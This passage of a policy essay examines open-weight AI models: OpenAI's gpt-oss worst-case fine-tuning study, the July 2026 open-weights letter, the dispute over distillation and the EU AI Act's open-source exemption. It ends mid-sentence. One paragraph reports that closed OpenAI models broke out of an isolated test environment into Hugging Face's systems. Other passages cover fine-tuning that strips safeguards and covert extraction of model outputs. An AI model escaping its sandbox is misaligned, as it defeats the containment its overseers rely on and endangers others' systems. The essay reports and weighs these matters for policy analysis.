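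The comparison with other open models was uneven because OpenAI had adapted only its own model. The others might have scored higher after similar training, so the study may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. But it may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because the training sets were small and the surrounding software was simple. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better software might have improved the results, and ARTEX later showed how useful such software can be to attackers.

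### The threshold and the outside review

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices enough additional help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the adapted versions of gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking.

The adapted model was probably only slightly below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It was roughly as capable as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, but in July 2025 OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. OpenAI launched that product with safeguards on its own servers, which it could not have done with gpt-oss.

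OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. It added training data on correcting lab procedures, created a test from unpublished procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

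OpenAI also explained why it had rejected the other three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at each step in every test and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. The reviewers could improve the evidence through their recommendations, but they had no power to stop the release.

### Without comparable open models

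The Safety Advisory Group's verdict did not depend much on what other companies had released. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, and in biology they also had scores from human experts. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had released nothing, gpt-oss would presumably still have been below High.

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by asking whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the adapted gpt-oss was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out partway through the testing. Because these models had nearly caught up with gpt-oss, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. The same model would have added more risk if OpenAI had finished it a month or two earlier.

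This may not have changed the decision. OpenAI didn't say how large an advance would be too large, so it could have acknowledged an advance and still released the model, as long as the model stayed below High.

Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight to marginal risk than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company could do little after releasing the weights. This reasoning is odd, because a developer that cannot correct a mistake has more reason to worry about the total harm its model could do, whatever is already public. They do recognise part of the problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

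Because comparable models already existed, OpenAI also stood to lose fewer sales by releasing gpt-oss. Without those models, the company would have had stronger commercial and safety reasons to keep it closed, so we can't tell from the release which consideration mattered more.

### Could a bad result have stopped the release?

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues write in their 2025 study that its results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In the conference version (2026), they conclude only that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The later claim is easier to defend because an experiment can estimate harm, but only the people who made the decision know how much that estimate influenced it.

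There is good reason to think a bad result could have affected the release. OpenAI had defined High beforehand, tried hard to make its own model dangerous, and already postponed the release once. If the model had reached High, releasing it would have been very hard to justify, because the framework requires safeguards for such models and the study had just shown how easily an attacker could remove them.

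However, withholding gpt-oss after a bad result would have cost OpenAI little money, whereas Nvidia or Amazon would sell less computing if they withheld a popular model. OpenAI would have kept the customers who might otherwise have switched to gpt-oss, and would mainly have been embarrassed by breaking a public promise. It could also have trained and released a weaker model. So the case shows that a seller of closed models can assess an open one seriously, but it is poor evidence that an assessment would stop a release on which a company's income depends.

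For the same reason, OpenAI's warnings about open models need as much scrutiny as a chip seller's enthusiasm for them. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on social media in July 2026 that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". He may be right to worry, and his post is not company policy. But such a world would also badly hurt OpenAI's business, whereas a few weaker open models alongside its paid ones would not.

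### After gpt-oss

OpenAI has since released specialised open-weight models. Later in 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to check messages against a safety policy that the developer writes, under the same licence as the original (Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*). Around April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal data in text.

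Neither gpt-oss-safeguard nor Privacy Filter is a good test of whether OpenAI would repeat its worst-case study when it mattered. gpt-oss-safeguard would give an attacker little that gpt-oss did not already, so the earlier results largely apply to it. Privacy Filter labels words rather than writing answers, so it can't explain biology or hacking to anyone.

A stronger general-purpose open model would be a real test, but OpenAI had not released one by early November 2026. In late July, OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b on its Hugging Face page as its most advanced open model, and its list of releases from then until early November includes no open-weight model.

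Meanwhile, other companies' open models have improved a lot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put them about four months behind closed ones in September. OpenAI could now release a much better model than gpt-oss and truthfully report that it did not advance what open models can do. That model might still reach High, if OpenAI hasn't changed that threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach it, and thought that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to make a model hard to retrain for harm.

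Risk could therefore explain why gpt-oss has no successor, but so could the prices OpenAI charges for its closed models. In November 2026 it charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday use, and four times as much for the more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A programming job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $4 on Sol and $16 on Astra, compared with $0.27 on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. If OpenAI gave away a model as good as Sol, it could lose a lot of income. A model only slightly better than gpt-oss would take few sales from its closed models, but would attract little interest now that Amazon, Meta and several Chinese companies give away stronger ones.

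OpenAI could provide much better evidence of its motives by publishing a worst-case study of a model it had decided not to open. If that model reached High only after harmful training, the company would have a specific safety reason to withhold the weights. If it stayed well below High even after such training, lost sales would more likely explain the decision.

### Google's Gemini and Gemma

Like OpenAI, Google keeps its Gemini models closed and releases smaller open-weight models, called Gemma, which use research and technology from Gemini. The complement explanation suits Google better than OpenAI, because Google can earn money when customers run Gemma on its cloud. But Google also sells access to Gemini, so it has the same reason as OpenAI to keep its free models weaker than its paid ones.

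Wallace and colleagues criticised the 2024 technical reports on Gemma and Llama 3 for estimating harm from how often the released models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a retrained model will do, but the criticism was partly unfair to Meta, which had also tested whether Llama 3.1 helped people plan attacks. Google had less reason to run a worst-case test in 2024 because the first Gemma models were much weaker than gpt-oss. That excuse gets weaker as small models improve. A future Gemma could be too small to threaten Gemini's sales but capable enough to need such a test.

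## The July 2026 open-weights letter and the US policy dispute

In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations asked the US government in a public letter not to restrict open-weight models. About 200 more soon signed, including OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. Anthropic declined to sign. Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake, though they argued mostly about security, competition and China.

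### Earlier disputes

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and be able to shut the model down. Developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so supporters of open models feared that the first drafts would make it impossible to release large models openly. Wiener then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

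Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses both depended on closed models, disagreed about it. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic criticised the first version but wrote after the amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

In its July 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it left developers to decide whether to release their models openly and promised to encourage open models, partly because they could become a standard abroad.

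Other officials in the same administration were working on restrictions for Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted rules based on its powers over supply chains. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four plans.

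### From Kimi K3 to the letter

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Two House committees began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese models.

In June the government showed how it could stop people from using a closed model. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

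Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July at a much lower price than comparable models. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said possible responses included sanctions and placing it on the Entity List. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes weeks of debate among senior officials over options including sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

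Accounts differ on who asked for restrictions. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Lawfare repeated this claim from the same source, so it is not independent confirmation. The New York Times reported only that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Those could be limits on chips or distillation, which Anthropic openly supports. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

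### Who signed

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the letter as it appeared on 24 July, with the first 25 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes those who signed later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a total of 235 signatories by 2 August. The table lists the first 25 and some of the others.

| Company or organisation | Signed | What it mainly sells or does |
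|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell | 24 July | Chips and servers |
| Microsoft, IBM | 24 July | Software, cloud computing and consulting |
| Meta | 24 July | Advertising |
| Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection | 24 July | AI models, including open-weight ones |
| Arena, Hugging Face | 24 July | Services for comparing and sharing models |
| Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | 24 July | Software and online services, many of which use AI models |
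| Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | 24 July | Investment in start-ups |
| Linux Foundation, Mozilla | 24 July | Open-source software |
| American Innovators Network, Mariana Minerals | 24 July | Lobbying for start-ups; minerals |
| OpenAI | That weekend | Closed models |
| Google | That weekend | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models |
| Amazon, AMD, CoreWeave, Intel | Later list | Cloud computing and chips |
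| DoorDash, Spotify, Uber | Later list | Consumer services |
| Anthropic | No | Closed models |
| Apple | No | Phones and computers |
| Oracle | No | Databases and cloud computing |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. This works well for Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell computing. It works less well for Oracle, which also rents out computing, and for Apple, whose computers can run Muse Spark Open. Neither signed the letter, but that is weak evidence because many companies avoid open letters.

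OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by its sales, since free models compete with the ones it sells. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to release a model, and OpenAI was facing accusations of lobbying for a ban while it prepared to sell shares to the public. DoorDash had a more immediate interest, because the House committees were asking it about its use of Chinese models.

The signatories asked the government to provide more computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Much of the money for computing would presumably go to companies that signed. They did not mention China, although the proposals they were resisting concerned Chinese models. The omission let companies with different views sign the same text, but it leaves unclear whether they would object to a narrower measure, such as barring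 Chinese models from the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American companies from using Chinese ones.

His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this risk does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second worry is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in this respect, because their developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. But a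 ban on business use would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei supports stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Anthropic has a lot to gain from weaker competition. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. A ban on business use of Chinese models would have removed its cheapest serious competitors from the American market. Amodei acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his, but he opposed it. This is evidence against a purely commercial motive, though not very strong evidence, because a ban was unpopular with most of Anthropic's customers and partners.

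The measures he does support would also help Anthropic. Chip controls slow the training of Chinese models, and action against distillation makes Claude more expensive to imitate. Mandatory tests could block the release of an open model while allowing an equally capable closed one whose owner monitors its use. Anthropic could then sell that capability without competing against free models that have it.

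Each measure also has a plausible safety reason, and Amodei had set out the same concerns in January, before K3. That consistency doesn't tell us much about his motive, because Anthropic's commercial interest was the same then. We would learn more from whether Anthropic supports the release of an open model that passes testing, even one good enough to take customers from Claude, and whether it accepts bad findings about its own models. Axios reported that the June licence requirement followed a dispute in which the White House flagged a security vulnerability and Anthropic questioned how serious it was. Anthropic may have been right, but disputes like this are a reason to let somebody outside the company decide.

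Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. If China did not cooperate, mandatory tests would apply to Meta and Amazon but not Moonshot, and the strongest open models would keep coming from China.

### The quarrel over distillation

All sides accept some distillation. Companies routinely train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones. The sides disagree about training on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission.

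Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In practice, the administration seems to consider distillation illegitimate when it involves fake accounts, evasion of access limits or breaches of a company's terms. The letter's signatories and Amodei both want targeted legal measures, but most of the letter's passage on distillation defends the technique, which surprised Willison. A broad rule could hurt many of the signatories, because they distill models or build on models that others distilled, whereas Anthropic's outputs are the ones that people want to copy.

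The public evidence against Moonshot was thin in July. Officials asserted that it had copied Fable, while OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. This is better evidence that Chinese developers collect these outputs, but it doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from them.

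Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its training data. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint about theft awkward, but doesn't affect whether distillation is dangerous. The safety concern is that distillation gives defenders less time before an open model catches up with a closed one. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models, but not past them.

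In October Anthropic introduced its own countermeasures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which could be used to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic said its measures cut the reasoning people could extract by 90% to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defences make government intervention less necessary. If they work, Chinese models should fall further behind, but the new limits on chips in November could have the same effect, and it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

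### What the government did by December

The administration dropped the idea of a ban, at least for now. According to The Decoder, it did so after an outcry from technology companies and turned to making American models more competitive.

In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework under which companies can submit advanced models for government review before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework left out open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), its wording also prevents it from being read as restricting open models that are already public. The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

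The government thus exempts open models from the review it applies to closed ones, even though a company can correct a closed model after release but can't recall an open one. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, defended the exemption, arguing that a voluntary scheme was never going to work for Kimi or Qwen. He is probably right about Moonshot and Alibaba, which make those models, but Meta, Nvidia and Amazon also release open models and have good reasons to cooperate with the US government.

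Congress focused on government purchases and American alternatives to Chinese models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from theirs. An American company therefore could not sell the Pentagon a fine-tuned version of Qwen.

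The measures differ in which dangers they address:

| Measure | Status | Likely effect on an attacker who wants an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use of Chinese models | The administration considered it but did not adopt it | Almost none, because the attacker can ignore it |
| Liability for US companies that host Chinese models | The White House dropped it in 2025 | Makes renting harder but doesn't prevent downloads |
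| Limits on government purchases | Bills before Congress in October | None |
| Voluntary review before release | In force since August for closed models | None |
| Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of US chips | In force since 19 November | May delay future models but not existing ones |

The last of these is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the chip rule that may slow Moonshot's releases.

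Even a blacklist might achieve less than its supporters hope. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, was already on the Entity List, yet Hugging Face could download and run GLM-5.2 in July.

Some outside experts proposed a middle course. Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) rejected both a ban and inaction. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed testing every model for risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. Moonshot values access to that market, so it would have a reason to submit its models. But Amodei's objection to a ban applies here too, because attackers could still get a model that failed. Tests would reduce misuse only if developers feared losing the market enough to change the model or withhold its weights.

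### Open-source software and open weights

The signatories first argue from the history of open-source software that AI could benefit from openness in the same way, but only part of the comparison holds.

Programmers can find and fix flaws by reading source code, and everyone who installs the corrected version is safer. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and a hidden behaviour may not show up in ordinary tests. Fine-tuning a copy to fix a flaw also doesn't protect people who use the original.

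Open-source software and open-weight models also create different dangers. A flaw in a web server endangers the people who run it, so they want the update. A model that is good at hacking mostly endangers people other than its users, and an attacker has no reason to install a version that refuses to help him. Transparency may well make software more secure, but that is little evidence about whether publishing a tool for attacking software does.

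The comparison between software and models is more accurate for practical control. People can keep using their own copy of either after the developer loses interest, and the case for customer control depends on their being able to do so.

### Competition and customer control

The signatories argue that when many companies can host and adapt the same model, those companies compete on price and quality, and customers can switch between them. Restrictions, they argue, would leave a few sellers of closed models with more power over prices.

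Amodei accepts much of this, at least for some uses, even though his company would benefit if it were false. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* likewise expects cheap models from Nvidia to put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

However, few companies can afford to train a leading model, so customers who want the next version still depend on one of those developers, even when hosts compete to serve the current version. The developer may attach new conditions to the next version, as Moonshot did with K3. The House committees warn that a model that is cheap to adopt can become expensive once customers depend on it.

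Customers keep the version of an open model they have downloaded. Customers who relied on Fable in June lost it overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government, while a company running its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. The argument that open weights give customers control is therefore strong, even if they affect prices less than the signatories suggest.

### Countering Chinese influence

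Supporters of American open models also argue that people around the world will adopt whichever free models are best, and that the country that develops those models will gain influence. If the United States restricts its own open models, they say, China will gain that influence instead.

China's government seems to see it this way. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it.

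But this argument conflicts with the previous one, because if open weights free customers from depending on a supplier, they should also free them from depending on a Chinese supplier. A downloaded model doesn't need Moonshot's servers, whereas a network operator with Huawei equipment needs Huawei for parts and updates. The committees reply that companies build models into other products under new names, so tracing and replacing them can take months. That seems right for a model built deep into a large company's software, but much less so for one behind a simple chatbot. Both arguments can be partly true, but they can't both hold in full.

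Another problem is that the Chinese army can download American open models too. As long as the best open models are Chinese, an American model that only matches them gives the army little it doesn't already have. But if an American open model took a clear lead, the release that won over foreign developers would also give China's government abilities it could otherwise get only through distillation or its own research. The argument is therefore stronger for releasing good American models than for releasing the best one.

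### Defenders and the balance of power

Zuckerberg argued in his August essay that wide access to powerful AI makes the world safer. The argument has three steps:

1. Attackers will get capable AI whatever the law says.
2. If the weights are public, defenders get the same abilities.
3. Defenders with the same abilities can usually hold attackers off, because there are more of them and they have more computing power.

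An incident in July supports the second step. During a test, closed OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so the company used an open model on its own machines. The incident also supports the signatories' point that closed models can fail in dangerous ways.

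Amodei disputes the third step. He thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more, and he worries most about biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials instead of knowledge, which would fail if Amodei is right that the materials are easy to get. In software, defenders at least have a chance to fix a flaw before somebody uses it, though the attacks of autumn 2026 showed that many defenders are slow to do so.

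The first step is also weaker than it looks. Some attackers will get capable AI anyway, but it matters when they get it and how much they pay, and a release can change both.

Zuckerberg's second reason for wide access is that it prevents any company or government from becoming too powerful. But in 2024 he argued that large institutions could check small attackers because they could run more AI. By the same reasoning, a government or a company like Meta can overpower an individual who has the same weights and a home computer. Open weights protect that individual from losing access when a provider cuts her off, but they do much less to make her as powerful as those institutions.

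### The comparison with dumping

Dean Ball of OpenAI compares free Chinese models with dumping, in which a company sells goods abroad below cost or below the price at home. He worries that if free models take customers from closed models, the income that funds the research that moves AI forward will disappear, and the research will stop.

Suppose a new model would cost a developer 1,000 to train, and the developer expects 100 customers to pay 12 each. It expects to take in 1,200, so it trains the model. If a rival's free model would attract 30 of those customers, the developer expects only 840 and doesn't train the new model. The 30 customers who switch save 360 in total, but the 70 who wanted the better model never get it. If the rival relied on distillation, it also loses the model it was going to copy.

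The House committees report that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. This is some evidence of dumping, but a low price alone doesn't show it, since another copy of a model costs almost nothing to make.

Buyers usually fear dumping because the seller can raise its prices once its competitors are gone. A developer cannot raise the price of weights people already have, but it can charge for the next version or keep it closed. American developers would then have to re-enter the market, which could take years if they had stopped training large models. According to the committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

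Anthropic's customers were still paying premium prices in July 2026, according to Axios. The argument is a prediction about what would happen if open models got much closer to the best closed ones. Falling research budgets at OpenAI or Anthropic would be evidence for it.

It also assumes that faster research is good. On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who think the leading companies are moving too fast to be safe may not mind if those companies lose some research income.

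### What a commercial interest changes

Nvidia would say that defenders need open models even if it weren't true, so its statement is weak evidence. But Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, and Hugging Face's experience in July is equally good evidence whoever cites it. Rejecting arguments because of commercial interest would mean rejecting Anthropic's warnings as well as Nvidia's reassurances, along with the views of almost everyone else who knows the industry well.

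People's interests affect which evidence they offer. The letter's signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The only severe misuse they name is cyberattacks, which they mention to explain why defenders need capable models. They never mention biological or chemical weapons, where the argument about defenders is weakest. Meta, one of the first to sign, had found in April that its own Muse Spark needed safeguards in that area.

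The signatories also give no test results and no level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model, though a short letter has to leave things out, and some signatories may not have thought about biology at all. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Like Zuckerberg's plan to adjust once harmful cases appear, this standard suits closed models much better than open ones.

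Amodei discusses biology at length but says much less about how his proposals would affect Anthropic's competitors. He also does not say how much less risky closed models are, although his case for treating open weights with more suspicion depends on that difference.

Someone who doesn't profit from the answer needs to check claims like these. The House committees warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. They rely partly on an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. In October, Epoch AI independently estimated the gap at six to seven months. The two figures are close, so the company's report was probably not far wrong, but a government setting policy by the six-month mark would reach opposite conclusions from them.

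## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires safety testing that Washington left voluntary. Developers of the most capable models must test them for severe risks whether or not they publish the weights. Developers of less capable models are exempt from some duties if they release them as open source. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

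### What an open licence removes

The table combines the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main rule, with the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | No | Yes |
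| Inform companies that build the model into their products | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and describe its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.

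The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model already reveals much of what the documentation would contain. The copyright and training-data duties remain because the weights don't show what the developer trained on. But the weights don't show how the developer tested the model either, so by the same reasoning the testing documentation should have stayed compulsory. Regulators can download an open model and test it themselves, and they can still ask its developer for information, but a developer that never had to write up its tests may have little to provide.

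### Where the exemption ends

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Article 51* presumes that a model has capabilities that advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

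The exemption ends there because it is based on transparency. Publishing the weights lets people inspect a model but doesn't make it less useful to an attacker.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training starts. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. The Commission won't exclude a model because of its safeguards, since it regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. This is particularly sensible for open models, because users can remove the safeguards.

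The EU amended the Act in July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* says that, among other changes, the amendment gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendment did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the open-source exemption.

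Some of the Act's enforcement powers work poorly for open-weight models. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Under the guidelines, this normally means that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the threshold, that is over 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than an attacker needs to remove safeguards.

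### Which licences qualify

The guidelines don't name any licences, so readers have to infer from the conditions whether a particular licence qualifies. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

| Licence | Example | Free and open-source under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Muse Glimmer, gpt-oss | Yes |
| MIT | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes |
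| MIT with a naming rule | Kimi K2 | Unsettled |
| Llama licence | Llama 3 | No |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | No |
| Muse Model License | Muse Spark Open | Probably not |

Apache 2.0 and MIT qualify because their main condition, keeping the copyright and licence notices, is one that the guidelines allow.

Some commercial limits disqualify a licence from the exemption. The guidelines' examples include requiring further permission above a certain number of monthly users, as Llama's licence does above 700 million, and requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Moonshot's rule that large hosts must make a deal fails on the second ground, as does Amazon's similar rule for Ergo. The Muse Model License also fails if some developers have to pay, as Meta's announcement suggests.

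Kimi K2's naming rule, which applies only to very successful products, is harder to classify. The guidelines allow conditions that ensure attribution, but not restrictions that depend on the number of users. A court could reasonably decide that displaying a name on a screen is just attribution. Safety restrictions are also open to dispute. A developer may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights if the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly single out particular users.

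The guidelines allow a company to sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version alongside a free model, as long as people can use the free model without buying them. DeepSeek can therefore charge for hosting and Nvidia can sell chips. The exemption allows the complement strategy, but not the licence terms that some companies use to protect their share of the gain. Moonshot, which sells little besides its models, cannot charge large hosts and keep the exemption, even though charging them does not make K3 more dangerous.

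Developers seem willing to give up the exemption for their best models. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for the small Qwen3.8-27B but added commercial limits to the flagship Qwen3.8-Max. Meta made the same distinction between Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. The Act gives them little reason to license their best models more openly, because a model with systemic risk gets no exemption under any licence.

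### Meta under the Act

The exemption doesn't depend on how a model compares with the same company's other models. A company's best model can qualify if it is modest enough and has the right licence, while its second-best may not qualify because it can still have systemic risk. Constantin is therefore only partly right that the exemption is built around Meta's choice to open its weaker models and keep its best one closed.

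Muse Spark Open may be over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. With 42 billion active weights, the model would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. The Commission also counts later training and the generation of private training data towards the total. If the model is over the threshold, Meta must assess and reduce its risks regardless of the licence.

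Muse Glimmer probably qualifies for the exemption, but Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, and it is unclear whether the two count as separate models. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after its main training run belongs to the same model, and distillation is one of the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw. Yet a developer adding up the computing behind a distilled model may leave out the computing used to train the parent. If Glimmer is a separate model with 30 billion weights, it would have to be trained on more than 55 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If it is a version of Muse Spark, it could share the larger model's classification and lose the exemption. Treating Glimmer as a separate model seems more natural because it has its own weights, but the guidelines don't say which is correct.

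Meta declined to sign the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in 2025 that Europe was on the wrong path. Meta still has the same duties, but must show in another way that it meets them, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. The European Commission warns that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to test their models. Meta can't rely on an official technical standard instead, because the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

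### How the definition changes what developers release

A regulator that rewards openness has to decide how open a model must be to qualify. In a NeurIPS paper, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study how that decision affects two companies. The regulator first announces a threshold *θ* for counting as open and a penalty *p* for models below it. A developer that has already trained a model of quality *α*₀ then chooses its openness *ω*, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Finally, a second company adapts the model and raises its quality to *α*₁. In the EU, the penalty corresponds to the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from, not a fine for breaking the law.

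The developer's profit is

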